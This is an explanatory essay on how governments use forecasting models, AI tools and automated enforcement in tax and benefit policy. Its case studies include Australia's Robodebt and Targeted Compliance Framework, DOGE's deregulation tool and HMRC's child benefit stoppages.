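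These figures depend on the baseline. A minimum tax on very high incomes was due to lapse after one year and the budget renewed it, so Duchesne and colleagues counted the renewal as an effect of the budget. If they had treated the tax as already permanent, the loss at the top would have been roughly half as large. The figures also depend on the year chosen. The budget withdraws a supplement to family allowances for children over 14, but only for children born after April 2012, so few families lose it in 2026. The measure saves about €250 million that year and about €1 billion once it applies fully. By then, the budget as a whole lowers the standard of living of single parents with three or more children by 1.3% on average.

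Revenue from the same minimum tax fell far short of forecasts. The government expected it to raise about €2 billion for 2025. Taxpayers had to pay 95% of it in advance that December, and those payments came to less than €400 million. The institute's own static estimate had been about €1.2 billion, with a warning that people would probably rearrange their affairs to pay less. Outdated data was not the main problem. When the researchers updated their data, the static estimate rose to €1.8 billion for 2026, even further from the amount collected.

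Some taxpayers may have miscalculated, in which case the final bills will bring in more. The model also could not identify one-off income, only a quarter of which counts towards the tax. Duchesne and colleagues then tested whether postponed investment income alone could explain the government's new, lower forecast of €700 million. For that to be true, the people liable for the tax would have had to cut that income by 60%, which would have cost the state about €7.5 billion in other revenue. The researchers thought this implausible and concluded that there were probably several causes. This is a good use of a model because the calculation ruled out a simple explanation that might have sounded convincing.

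A British example shows how much a policy's estimated benefit can depend on how success is defined. In November 2025 the government announced that it would abolish the two-child limit, which denied families extra Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit) for a third or later child. HM Treasury's *Budget 2025 Policy Costings* (2025) included "taking 450,000 children out of poverty" in the measure's title. The figure comes from the Department for Work and Pensions' *Removing the two-child limit on Universal Credit* (2025), which reported four measures of poverty. It estimated that 450,000 fewer children would be in poverty in the financial year ending in 2030, measured by relative income after housing costs. On each of the other three measures, the reduction was 250,000 or 300,000. IFS's *Two-child limit* estimates a reduction of 630,000, but in absolute poverty and in the long run.

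None of these four numbers is wrong, and the department published them all. It is reasonable to measure poverty after housing costs. But the title of a budget measure has room for only one number, and the government picked the largest.

The cost and poverty estimates also rest on different assumptions about how many families will claim. The Treasury estimated a static cost of £2,715 million in 2029–30. It then assumed that the higher payment would persuade some families to start claiming, 11% of those newly entitled and 22% of those who had been entitled but had not claimed. This raised the cost to £3,095 million. The Treasury says the assumption "reflects judgement", and the Office for Budget Responsibility, an independent forecaster, checks such costings. The department's poverty estimate leaves out the extra claims. Dividing the final cost by 450,000 to get a price per child therefore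 combines a cost that includes those claims with a poverty estimate that does not.

### Robust decisions and optimal ones

When analysts cannot agree on how people will respond to a policy, a single best forecast is a poor basis for choosing one. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the American research organisation RAND, sets out an alternative now usually called robust decision making. Analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without first agreeing on which is most likely, and look for options that do acceptably well in most of them. They then search for the conditions under which a promising option fails and try to redesign it.

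One way to compare options is by regret, the gap between what an option achieves in a given future and what the best available option would have achieved in that future:

regret = best result in that future − this option's result in that future

The worked reform gives a small example, if the flat cut of 8.75 would not change anybody's earnings.

| Option | Saving if nobody changes their earnings | Saving if the top group cuts its earnings to 250 | Loss to a household without earnings |
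|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw benefit at 60% | 17,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Cut the basic benefit by 8.75 | 17,500 | 17,500 | 8.75 |
| Keep the current rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Measured by savings, the higher withdrawal rate has no regret in the first future and a regret of 15,000 in the second. The flat cut has no regret in either, so it is the robust choice for a ministry that cares only about savings. It is also the only option that takes money from people with no other income. A ministry that also cares about these people could raise the rate to 55% first, and go on to 60% only if earnings hold up. Lempert and his colleagues favour adaptive plans like this because officials can learn before committing fully.

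The method still depends on judgement, because someone has to choose which futures to include and what counts as "tolerably well". An analyst can make almost any option look fragile by adding enough disastrous futures. The method is also a lot of work, and for a small change with well-measured effects, an ordinary forecast with a range would be good enough. Its advantage is that it shows officials what would have to happen for a policy to fail. In the worked reform, for example, the top group's earnings would have to fall below 242.

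*The AI Economist*, first released in 2020 by Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce, tested tax policies in a simulated economy. Programs gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income, while another program, the planner, set the tax rates. All of them learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The planner's reward was equality multiplied by productivity, and its taxes scored 16% higher on that measure than those set by a well-known formula from tax economics.

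Unlike static models, the simulation allowed for workers changing their behaviour as taxes changed. The simulated workers even learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods. But a few programs building houses on a grid are much simpler than a national economy. More important for a ministry, the researchers chose the objective, and the same software would have recommended different taxes with a different one. They multiplied equality by productivity, which means that a 10% fall in equality is acceptable whenever productivity rises by more than about 11%. Few voters have considered that trade-off, and no parliament has adopted it.

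Critics can at least challenge a stated objective, as they can a published benefit formula, and they have more to challenge when the user sets the limits. *Tax reform as a constrained optimization problem* (2025) describes software that minimises the loss of revenue while guaranteeing chosen taxpayers a certain income. In one of its examples, child benefit stays fixed and nobody may lose more than 60% of any extra earnings to tax and withdrawn benefits. Such guarantees are close to what politicians promise, so parliament could debate them. Parliament would still have to ask why child benefit was protected and some other payment was not.

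### Simulated citizens and drafted analysis

A budget model cannot predict whether people would support or understand a reform. Some researchers have tried to find out by asking a language model to answer survey questions as if it were a particular person, such as a retired nurse in Ohio. This is much cheaper than surveying people, and a ministry could repeat it for every version of a proposal.

The agreement between simulated and real people's answers varies. One of the best results comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The method worked well partly because the researchers had already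 interviewed everyone at length, which a ministry would hope to avoid by using a model.

The results are weaker when the model is given only a short demographic description of each person. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, reports a test by Lee and colleagues on opinions about global warming. Accuracy was promising when the researchers supplied more facts about the respondents, but bias persisted for under-represented groups. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) describes an earlier study by Bisbee and colleagues that compared synthetic answers with a human survey. The synthetic answers matched the survey's broad averages, but they varied too little, changed when the researchers reworded the prompt, and produced different statistical relationships from those in the survey.

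Too little variation in a model's output is a serious fault for policy work. If a reform slightly benefits most people but ruins 3% of them, the model's average can look right even when it leaves out almost everyone in that 3%. Ministries run consultations largely to find those people.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) tested how well models reproduce the whole spread of opinion within a group, using answers from a panel of Americans run by the Pew Research Center. It compared base models, trained only to continue text, with models further trained to behave as assistants, and argues that base models are more suitable for simulations that have to generate text. It still calls for checking any synthetic respondents against real population data before they inform a decision. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cautions against replacing surveys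 of people with simulated samples, particularly for groups that are scarce in the training data. It also warns that somebody could present synthetic opinion as real, or test manipulative messages on simulated publics.

These warnings are more persuasive because they come from people who build the simulations. A ministry could reasonably use simulated citizens to find confusing questions in a draft survey, but a language model's prediction is not yet good grounds for telling parliament that the public supports a measure.

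Language models can also draft the analysis, where the answers are easier to check. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) gave leading models all the information needed for simplified American tax returns, and the models calculated fewer than a third correctly. They misused tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged eligibility. Models have improved a great deal since then. In October 2026, the best model scored 76.93% on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests help with American food assistance. The two tests' scores are not comparable, but even the later one is too low for a ministry to accept a model's figures unchecked.

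A sensible arrangement has the language model search documents and draft explanations while a tested program does the arithmetic. LexImpact works roughly like this. According to *From Paris*, none of LexImpact's tools relies on AI for core functions, because parliament needs calculations that anybody can reproduce and AI output can vary. The team is experimenting with AI to detect when a law has changed, and a person still checks the result.

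Ministries can test a drafting tool on their own questions. Mathematica's *Trusting your LLM* describes a suitable design, which uses 35 statistical tasks with known correct answers. The testers ran each task with and without letting the model execute code on the data.

### Choosing regulations to repeal

Analysts in the cases so far set out to compare options, but the American government was much closer to a conclusion when it started using AI to review regulations. In February 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, executive order 14219 directed agencies to review all their regulations with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then led informally. Agencies had to check whether each rule was consistent with the law and the administration's policy, and whether its public benefits justified its burdens.

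DOGE then developed an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI* quotes a DOGE presentation dated 1 July 2025, obtained by the Washington Post, which claimed that "50% of all federal regulations can be eliminated". The Express Tribune's *DOGE deploys AI to target thousands of federal regulations* adds that the tool was to examine about 200,000 rules, identify those no longer required by law and help remove half by the first anniversary of President Trump's return to office. According to the presentation, the tool had drafted "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The White House had not formally endorsed the whole plan.

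A round figure with a deadline looks more like a target than a finding. The screening question also covers only whether the law requires a rule, not whether the rule is worth having. Congress often permits an agency to make a rule without requiring it, and such a rule may still be worthwhile. To answer the executive order's question about benefits, someone would have to estimate what each rule prevents. Even the narrow legal question may have been too hard for the software, judging by the headline of TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*.

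Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI in Government* (2025) that software cannot be an objective analyst in this setting, because the people proposing its use are openly ideological. They mention similar proposals in Ohio, Virginia and Congress, and contrast these with Ireland, where people rather than AI revised the statute book in a nonpartisan way. They do not object to the technology itself, and think AI is well suited to finding outdated or redundant provisions.

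An elected government is entitled to want fewer regulations. But a list of rules to cut can look like the result of an impartial search when software produces it, even though the people who ordered it chose both the question and the approximate length of the answer. Another administration could instruct the same kind of tool to find hazards that no rule covers and would get an equally long list of regulations to add. Critics can challenge a government's aim of cutting half its rules more easily if it states that aim openly than if the aim appears only in a prompt.

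### How advice becomes a decision

Analysts can take a decision away from ministers by the way they present the options, usually without intending to. A busy official who receives one recommendation, or a ranked list with a clear winner, may see no reason to consider the alternatives. The ranking depends on weights the official may never see. In the worked example of the reform, a table sorted by savings in the more pessimistic scenario would put the flat cut first, and the loss to households without earnings would appear only in a footnote, if at all.

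Assumptions also get left out as a number is copied from one document to the next. The British take-up rates came with a plain warning, but a newspaper or minister repeating the final cost is unlikely to mention it. Once a government puts a forecast in a budget or in the name of a policy, officials have a reason to defend it, and they may manage the policy so that the number comes true. Parliament can also require the use of a model by law. Dutch authorities, for instance, must use the nitrogen model AERIUS when they consider building permits.

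Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that turning evidence into policy requires judgements about timing, audience, feasibility and trust that nobody can derive from the evidence itself. They leave open whether software might one day show something like practical judgement, but argue that any decision exercising governing authority needs an accountable structure around it, however good the software's output is. This seems true of budget models too, since somebody would still have had to be accountable for the French minimum tax even if the forecast had been perfect.

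Ministries can guard against most of this with ordinary office practice. Analysts should present several options, including no change, and leave them unranked unless the minister has stated the weights. Someone who favours one option can still surround it with absurd alternatives. Letting opponents run the model themselves helps, as French members of parliament can do for their own amendments with the LexImpact simulator. Outsiders can also use the simulator, but they have to request the detailed budget figures by email and pass a data-protection check.

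Analysts should give each forecast with a range and state the assumption that affects it most. A range of 2,500 to 23,500 shows a minister that the policy depends on how 500 households respond, so she can ask for better evidence on their response, even if a single figure of 17,500 would be more comfortable. Analysts should also publish the baseline, the data and the behavioural assumptions, and revisit the forecast when the results arrive, as the French researchers did. HM Treasury has published a record of its use of PolicyEngine that links to the code and names its Chief Data Officer as the senior responsible owner. The officer can answer for the model, but not for the policies that ministers choose with its help.

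Whoever makes the policy choice should sign a short record of the options, the forecasts and the reasons. In the worked example, the minister might write that she chose the 60% rate over the flat cut because she did not want to take money from households with no earnings. She would note that the estimated saving ran from 2,500 to 23,500 a week and that a household still earning 300 would lose 25. She might also commit the ministry to checking earnings after a year and reconsidering the rate if the top group's average had fallen below 242.

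## What happens when software enforces the rules

Software that enforces a rule can stop a person's income on the day it registers a breach, before anyone at the agency has looked at the case. A minister who sets the wrong benefit withdrawal rate, by contrast, can look at the figures after a year and change it. Much of the best evidence on how automated enforcement goes wrong comes from Australia, where two welfare systems penalised people unlawfully for years.

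### From a duty to a penalty

Suppose the woman who missed her March interview because she was in hospital already receives income support, and the agency has automated the whole process. Designers first turn her duty to attend into code. They may reduce it to a yes-or-no check of whether she attended, leaving out the statute's exception for good reason. If parliament later changes the duty, the program will keep applying the old one until somebody rewrites it.

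The program then receives data, often from someone who collected them for another purpose. If a receptionist forgets to record that a claimant turned up, an official reading the file might wonder why someone with two years of perfect attendance was suddenly absent, but the program treats the claimant as absent.

The program infers a breach from the data. It is a short step from an empty attendance field to a missed interview, but a much longer one from a missing record of a man's flight home to the conclusion that he has emigrated. An official who doubted that conclusion could phone him to check.

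The program stops the payment at once, as it does for everyone who reaches this point. An official with discretion could decide that stopping it would be too harsh, or pointless because the woman came in the next morning.

To undo the penalty, the woman must then find out that her payment has stopped, work out why, and prove that she was in hospital, perhaps while still ill and without money. An agency would normally have to show that she broke a rule before punishing her, but in practice automation means the penalty comes first and she has to show that it was wrong. The agency's count of its errors omits people who never manage to object.

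### Software as a form of regulation

Legal scholars noticed decades ago that technology can regulate behaviour, as law does. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the American law professor Lawrence Lessig listed four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning how a place is built. Drivers can ignore a speed limit and risk a fine, but a speed bump slows them whether or not they know the law. Lessig argued that software regulates people on the internet as directly as a speed bump regulates drivers. He worried that governments and companies could use it to impose rules that nobody had debated or even noticed.

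The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls the extreme form technological management. In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), he distinguishes rules that tell people what they ought to do from designs that leave them no other option. For example, a car that won't start when it detects alcohol on the driver's breath prevents drunk driving, but it also stops a driver who has had two glasses of wine from taking an injured child to hospital, which a court could have excused afterwards.

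When software enforces benefit rules, a claimant can still miss a required interview but can't avoid the penalty. Without the software, an official has to notice the breach, hear the claimant's explanation and decide to act, and the case can end at any of these points. These steps leave room for favouritism and laziness, but they also let officials use the exceptions that parliament wrote into the law.

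Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, argues in *Code-Driven Law* (2020) that turning legal text into code removes room to argue about what a rule means. People can read words such as "good reason" in more than one way, so a claimant can argue for her reading and a court may accept it. A programmer has to choose one reading in advance, which Hildebrandt's subtitle calls "freezing the future". Defenders of automation can reply that, in principle, courts still have the last word and agencies can update their code, but these safeguards depend on someone bringing a case or rewriting the program.

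### Robodebt

The Australian government announced the scheme later known as Robodebt in its 2015 budget. People on unemployment and student benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that paid them. The tax office received annual totals from employers. Centrelink had compared the two for years, and when they differed, an officer investigated, often by asking the employer for payslips. It managed about 20,000 of these reviews a year. From 2016, software did most of the reviewing, and at its peak the scheme started about 20,000 reviews a week.

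The program sent the person a letter asking her to explain the difference online. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be five years old, the program recalculated her benefit as if she had earned her annual income in equal amounts each fortnight.

In an invented example, a woman earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full benefit. She then finds work, leaves the benefit and earns 2,000 in each of the next 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is 26,000, an average of 1,000 a fortnight. Suppose that claimants can earn 150 a fortnight without losing anything and that each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. On an income of 1,000, the reduction is:

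0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 425

The program therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by 425 in each of the 13 fortnights, or 5,525 in all, although she owes nothing. A second claimant who earned 1,000 every fortnight but reported no income would get the same bill.

| | Honest claimant | Dishonest claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit | 0 | 1,000 |
| Earnings in each of the other 13 fortnights | 2,000 | 1,000 |
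| Annual income in the tax record | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| Debt calculated by averaging | 5,525 | 5,525 |
| Debt actually owed | 0 | 5,525 |

However well the software works, an annual income figure cannot distinguish underreported income from income earned unevenly over the year. A mismatch with the tax record was a reasonable ground for asking questions, but Robodebt treated it as proof of a debt whenever people did not answer. It was most likely to be wrong about people with irregular work, who make up a large share of those who move on and off benefits.

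In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation, which sets benefits fortnight by fortnight. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals also ruled against averaged debts. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, did so several times. The government did not appeal these rulings or stop averaging. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so few other people with debts heard about them.

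The scheme ended after Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court. The government had seized her tax refund towards a debt of about A$2,750. In November 2019 it announced that it would no longer rely on averaging alone, and conceded her case a few days later. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation.

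A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It had heard from the families of people who killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for debts. It found that officials had misled the Ombudsman during an earlier investigation, and that the debt scheme had cost about A$565 million more than it saved. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes a passage in which the commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm.

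Automation is only part of the explanation. An officer who divided an annual income by 26 would have produced the same false debt, and Centrelink kept averaging incomes after it brought staff back into the process. But automation removed the call to the employer, the step most likely to expose the error, and multiplied the number of cases by about fifty.

The aftermath has lasted longer than the scheme. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the code of conduct 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people referred by the Royal Commission, then reversed that decision in February 2025. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, after their lawyers argued that the Royal Commission had uncovered evidence of what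 officials knew. The Royal Commission had also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, which the government was still preparing in 2026.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

In July 2018, while Robodebt was still running, Australia introduced another largely automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF). It penalises unemployed people who do not meet the conditions of their benefit, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the system, and Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, imposes the heavier penalties. For most job seekers, private companies called employment service providers set the tasks and record whether people have done them. The government pays these companies A$1.2 billion a year, according to the Australian Council of Social Service, an anti-poverty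 group (ACOSS 2025).

When a job seeker misses an appointment, the framework can suspend her payment until she gets back in touch. If she does so in time, she still receives the money, but late. If her provider does not accept her reason for missing the appointment, she also gets a demerit point. After three points the provider must discuss with her whether she can manage her tasks, and after five Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it decides that she can, she enters the Penalty Zone. There, a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs her one week's payment and a second costs two. A third cancels the benefit, and she must wait four weeks and apply again.

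Suspensions are common. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), which DEWR commissioned from the consulting firm, found that about 30% of the roughly 640,000 people in the framework had a payment suspended in the last three months of 2024. ACOSS counted a million suspensions in a year.

Until April 2022, the law required an official who found no reasonable excuse for a third failure to cancel the benefit. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response in the person's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

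Neither agency changed its process when the law changed. A Services Australia officer still considered the excuse and, if she rejected it, recorded the failure. The software then cancelled the payment immediately. It had no step for deciding whether to cancel, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the officers did not consider this either. The process therefore included a person, but she decided only what the old law had required.

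In the Ombudsman's account, this resulted from an ordinary misunderstanding. DEWR's policy staff wanted the amendment to support existing practice and assumed that the department's lawyers knew the system cancelled payments automatically. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked about the missing "must" in April 2021 and described a meeting about it as "critically important". Four days later, DEWR assured the agency that no processes would change, and there is no record that Services Australia raised the matter again.

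Routine checks missed the error because they were based on the assumption that the automation was lawful. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, the written instructions that programmers work from, but could not show that it had tested those rules against the statute. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024, but kept cancelling payments until 4 July. In the Ombudsman's view, DEWR had passed the risk of being wrong to job seekers.

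Parliament had foreseen some of this. The 2022 law also required DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, to issue a set of digital protections covering matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias. More than three years later, there was still only a draft. DEWR said it had delayed the work after the Robodebt commission so that the protections would match the government's wider reforms. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have issued them and revised them later. That seems right, since job seekers had neither the protections nor the reforms in the meantime.

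#### Who lost their payments

The Ombudsman concluded in August 2025 that every cancellation under this rule between April 2022 and July 2024 had been unlawful. An ombudsman's opinion does not bind a court, but DEWR accepted all seven recommendations. The August report puts the number of people affected at 964. A figure of 9,642 has also circulated, apparently because copying the text joins 964 to the number of the footnote that follows it. Some accounts use a total of 1,009, which includes 45 people who lost payments under a different rule after DEWR had decided to stop applying it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report published in December, counts 985 cancellations affecting the 964 people, so a few people lost their benefit twice.

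First Nations people made up 46% of those 964 but only about 16% of the people using the employment service. About a quarter of the group had a recorded difficulty such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

DEWR set out to compensate people who would have kept their payments if officials had used the discretion properly. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, or about two in three, at an average of about A$1,440 each. The Ombudsman still considered the scheme unfair. People who wanted more than the missed payments, for example because they had borrowed money to get by, had to make another claim and supply evidence from up to three years earlier.

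Other figures in the December report suggest that much depends on somebody asking people about their circumstances. Between July and September 2024, 61% of Services Australia's findings that a person could not manage their tasks were based on information the person had only just disclosed. By then, providers and software had given most of these people five demerit points.

#### How reliable the software was

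Deloitte examined the system from December 2024 to June 2025 and could not give an assurance that its decisions were sound. Programmers had repeatedly patched the code, leaving thousands of duplicated or conflicting lines. There was no evidence that the system had ever included a way for officials to exercise discretion. Three known faults had harmed at least 1,326 people, mostly by keeping them in the Penalty Zone too long. According to Deloitte, two of the three came from errors in the 2018 specification, which the code followed correctly. The third came from an attempt to repair the first.

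The department also had trouble switching enforcement off. If a suspended job seeker does not reconnect with her provider within four weeks, a separate rule cancels her benefit. The software started counting the four weeks too early, which gave people about two days less to reconnect. DEWR halted these cancellations in September 2024, but its staff had to stop them by hand, which is how the 45 people still lost their payments. Deloitte urged the department to block the software from sending cancellations that the secretary had paused. An agency should arguably build such a block before it automates any penalty.

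Deloitte also argued for keeping the framework running. It compared the 1,326 people with more than 640,000 cases a month over five years and calculated an error rate below 0.01%, compared with 5% to 6.5% for people who process data by hand. This comparison is weak. The denominator is about 38 million monthly cases, many of which involved no penalty, and a mistyped figure is not equivalent to a lost income. The rate also includes only the faults that DEWR had found and leaves out the 964 people. Among Penalty Zone cancellations after April 2022, the error rate was 100%.

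The same review's Final Report compared the TCF with systems in New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. Brookes's article *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*, on the news site InnovationAus, reported that none of the four relied heavily on automation, and that they used it mostly for analysis, not enforcement. All four directed their checks at riskier cases, while the TCF applied the same demerits to everybody. The review also found that senior officials responsible for the TCF did not know about defects that their secretary had publicly announced.

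The comparison needs some care because New Zealand has since automated some benefit suspensions, and the Netherlands had its own disaster with childcare benefits. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic in Sydney, discovered that the Final Report cited works that do not exist. Deloitte disclosed its use of a language model and repaid part of its fee. The report's web page, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records further corrections in February 2026. The main finding about discretion does not depend on the nonexistent works, because the Ombudsman reached it separately.

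#### Penalties resume

By March 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paused all payment reductions and cancellations for missed obligations, although suspensions continued. In August, its secretary promised not to resume the reductions and cancellations until the department could clearly show that the process was lawful (*Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report*, 2025).

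On 19 October 2026 the secretary announced that cancellations would return a week later. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) protested jointly with ACOSS and other groups that advise DEWR on the framework. They said the department had left important questions unanswered and had cancelled over 80,000 payments under these rules in a single year before the pause. There were only 985 Penalty Zone cancellations in more than two years, so most of the 80,000 must have come under other rules, such as the four-week limit for reconnecting.

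Penalties resumed on 26 October despite the groups' legal objections (The Point, *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards*, 2026). *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) claims that the system can again cancel a payment without human oversight, and that Amanda Rishworth, the minister responsible, would not say she was confident it was lawful. The centre is a campaigning organisation that opposes the penalties in principle. DEWR resumed only some of the powers it had paused and has had two years to repair the process.

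The number of unlawful past cancellations under the reconnection rule is also in dispute. The Ombudsman's December report refers to an analysis, covered by the Guardian, that put the number above 300,000. *Centrelink Scandal* (2026), an unsigned article and a weak source, says that DEWR broadly accepted the estimate but believed that 55% to 70% of the people had lost their eligibility by finding work. If that is right, most of these cancellations did little harm, but the software still could not distinguish people who had found work from those who had, for example, lost their phones.

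### When the record is wrong

The designers of the TCF misread or ignored the law, but a correctly coded rule can do the same damage when it runs on an incomplete record. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of "Mr D", a foreign citizen living in Australia with his wife and two children. The Department of Home Affairs had refused him a protection visa, and he appealed. One division of the appeals tribunal ruled in his favour and sent the case back to the department. Three months later another division, which was hearing his wife's appeal, noted that it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's because the tribunal had already decided it.

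The department recorded the second ruling as a finding of no jurisdiction and left out the reason. Under the regulations, a bridging visa, which lets people stay while they wait for a decision, ends if the holder has not appealed properly. The software treated the entry as a failure to appeal properly and cancelled Mr D's visa in October 2023. His employer then suspended him, and the family lost its only income.

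Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's ruling, which should have settled the matter. The department instead told Mr D to apply for a new visa. It rejected his first application on the mistaken ground that he had no valid case pending. It rejected the second because the department itself had failed to revoke the original cancellation. When he complained, staff told him they could not review a decision once it was made and told him to stop sending complaints. His third application succeeded, but by then he had gone more than two months without income.

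Officials handled every stage after the cancellation. They had the ruling and could have read it in a few minutes, but they trusted the status on the screen. The department has since agreed to apologise, tell Mr D how to claim compensation and review its safeguards.

The British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), made a similar mistake on a larger scale in 2025. Parents can lose child benefit if they spend more than about eight weeks abroad. HMRC obtained Home Office travel records, looked for claimants who appeared to have left the country and not returned, and stopped their payments. It then wrote to ask them for proof that they still lived in Britain.

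The records showed departures much more reliably than returns. Journalists at the Guardian and The Detail, a Belfast news site, found parents who had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, where British border officials do not check passengers. Others had booked a flight and never boarded it. In a trial, HMRC had compared the travel data with payroll records, but it dropped that check when it expanded the scheme. The check would have shown that many of these parents were still working in Britain. HMRC restored it after the press reports. By one count, HMRC had wrongly stopped 17,048 of 23,794 payments, or about 72%.

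HMRC had a legitimate aim, since some people do keep claiming benefit after they emigrate, and travel records were a sensible way to decide whom to ask. If HMRC had sent the same letters but kept paying until people had time to answer, it would have found most of the real cases at the cost of a few weeks' extra benefit for each.

### Why people accept speed cameras

Most people tolerate speed cameras and automated fines like those in the Netherlands. A defender of automation may argue that, if these are acceptable, software should also be allowed to stop benefit payments when the rule is clear.

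Speed cameras differ from the Robodebt and HMRC cases partly in the evidence they use. A camera is built and calibrated to measure the speed of a particular car and photograph it at the moment of the offence, and the driver can ask to see the picture. Robodebt inferred fortnightly earnings from an annual total, and HMRC inferred emigration from a missing entry. A camera does not establish who was driving, but the law deals with this openly by making the registered keeper liable or requiring her to name the driver.

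The penalty for ordinary speeding is also small and set in advance by parliament or a minister. A driver who pays a wrongful fine loses a limited sum, while a job seeker who loses her benefit may have nothing to live on. Fines can become serious too, because many countries increase them sharply when people pay late, and a poor driver who has moved house may learn of a ticket only after it has doubled.

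The timing of an appeal probably matters most. A Dutch driver who objects to a camera fine does not have to pay until the public prosecutor has decided. The appeal therefore adds the human judgement missing from automated enforcement before she has lost anything. If she explains that she was rushing to hospital, someone has to consider it.

| | Speed camera | Robodebt | TCF suspension | HMRC child benefit |
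|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a breach | Measured speed and a photograph | Annual income spread over fortnights | A record that the person missed a task | A departure with no recorded return |
| What the person loses | A fixed fine | Often thousands of dollars | Her main income until she reconnects | A regular payment for her children |
| When she loses it | After the deadline or a failed objection | Sometimes while still disputing the debt | Before anyone has heard her reason | Before she can send proof |

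The evidence for TCF suspensions is the most similar to the camera's, because a missed appointment is a simple fact that somebody usually observed. The two differ mainly in what people lose and when. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore recommended giving people in the Penalty Zone time, ideally five days, to get in touch or explain themselves before the software suspends their payment. The government would sometimes pay a person for five days longer than it had to, but a job seeker who was in hospital on the day of her appointment could say so while she still had money for rent.

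## Keeping the reasons for a decision visible

A job seeker who has five days to explain a missed appointment needs to know which appointment the agency thinks she missed. A tribunal reviewing the penalty needs the same information, and the official defending the penalty needs to know why the software treated her absence as a breach. Agencies lose track of these reasons in several ways, and sometimes conceal them.

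### Secrecy, complexity and unrecorded choices

People often call an unexplained system a "black box", a phrase that covers several different problems. An agency may know how its program works and refuse to tell anyone, often because a supplier claims the formula as a trade secret. A statistical model may be so complex that even its designers cannot say why it gave one person a high score. Or the program may be simple, but nobody wrote down why a programmer coded the law in a particular way.

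| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A supplier will not release the formula for care budgets | Contracts that allow disclosure, with a court or regulator inspecting anything that must stay confidential |
| Complexity | A neural network scores families for risk | A model that people can read, or a decision that does not rest on the score |
| Unrecorded choices | A programmer treats every absence without an excuse code as unexcused | A written record of each interpretation beside the legal text, and tests on sample cases |

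Each remedy solves only one problem. If an agency publishes the millions of weights in a neural network, that ends the secrecy, but a claimant still cannot tell why her claim was refused. If the agency replaces the network with a short list of rules, she can understand the rules but may still not know why they leave out hospital stays.

### Rules that change on the way into code

In the United States, an agency that makes a general rule normally has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. When it decides one person's case, it has to give that person notice and a chance to be heard. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that automated systems bypass both procedures. Programmers often change a rule while translating it into code, and the changed rule applies to everybody although nobody proposed or debated it. Calo and Citron later wrote that these changes happened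 more often through mistakes or inattention than by design.

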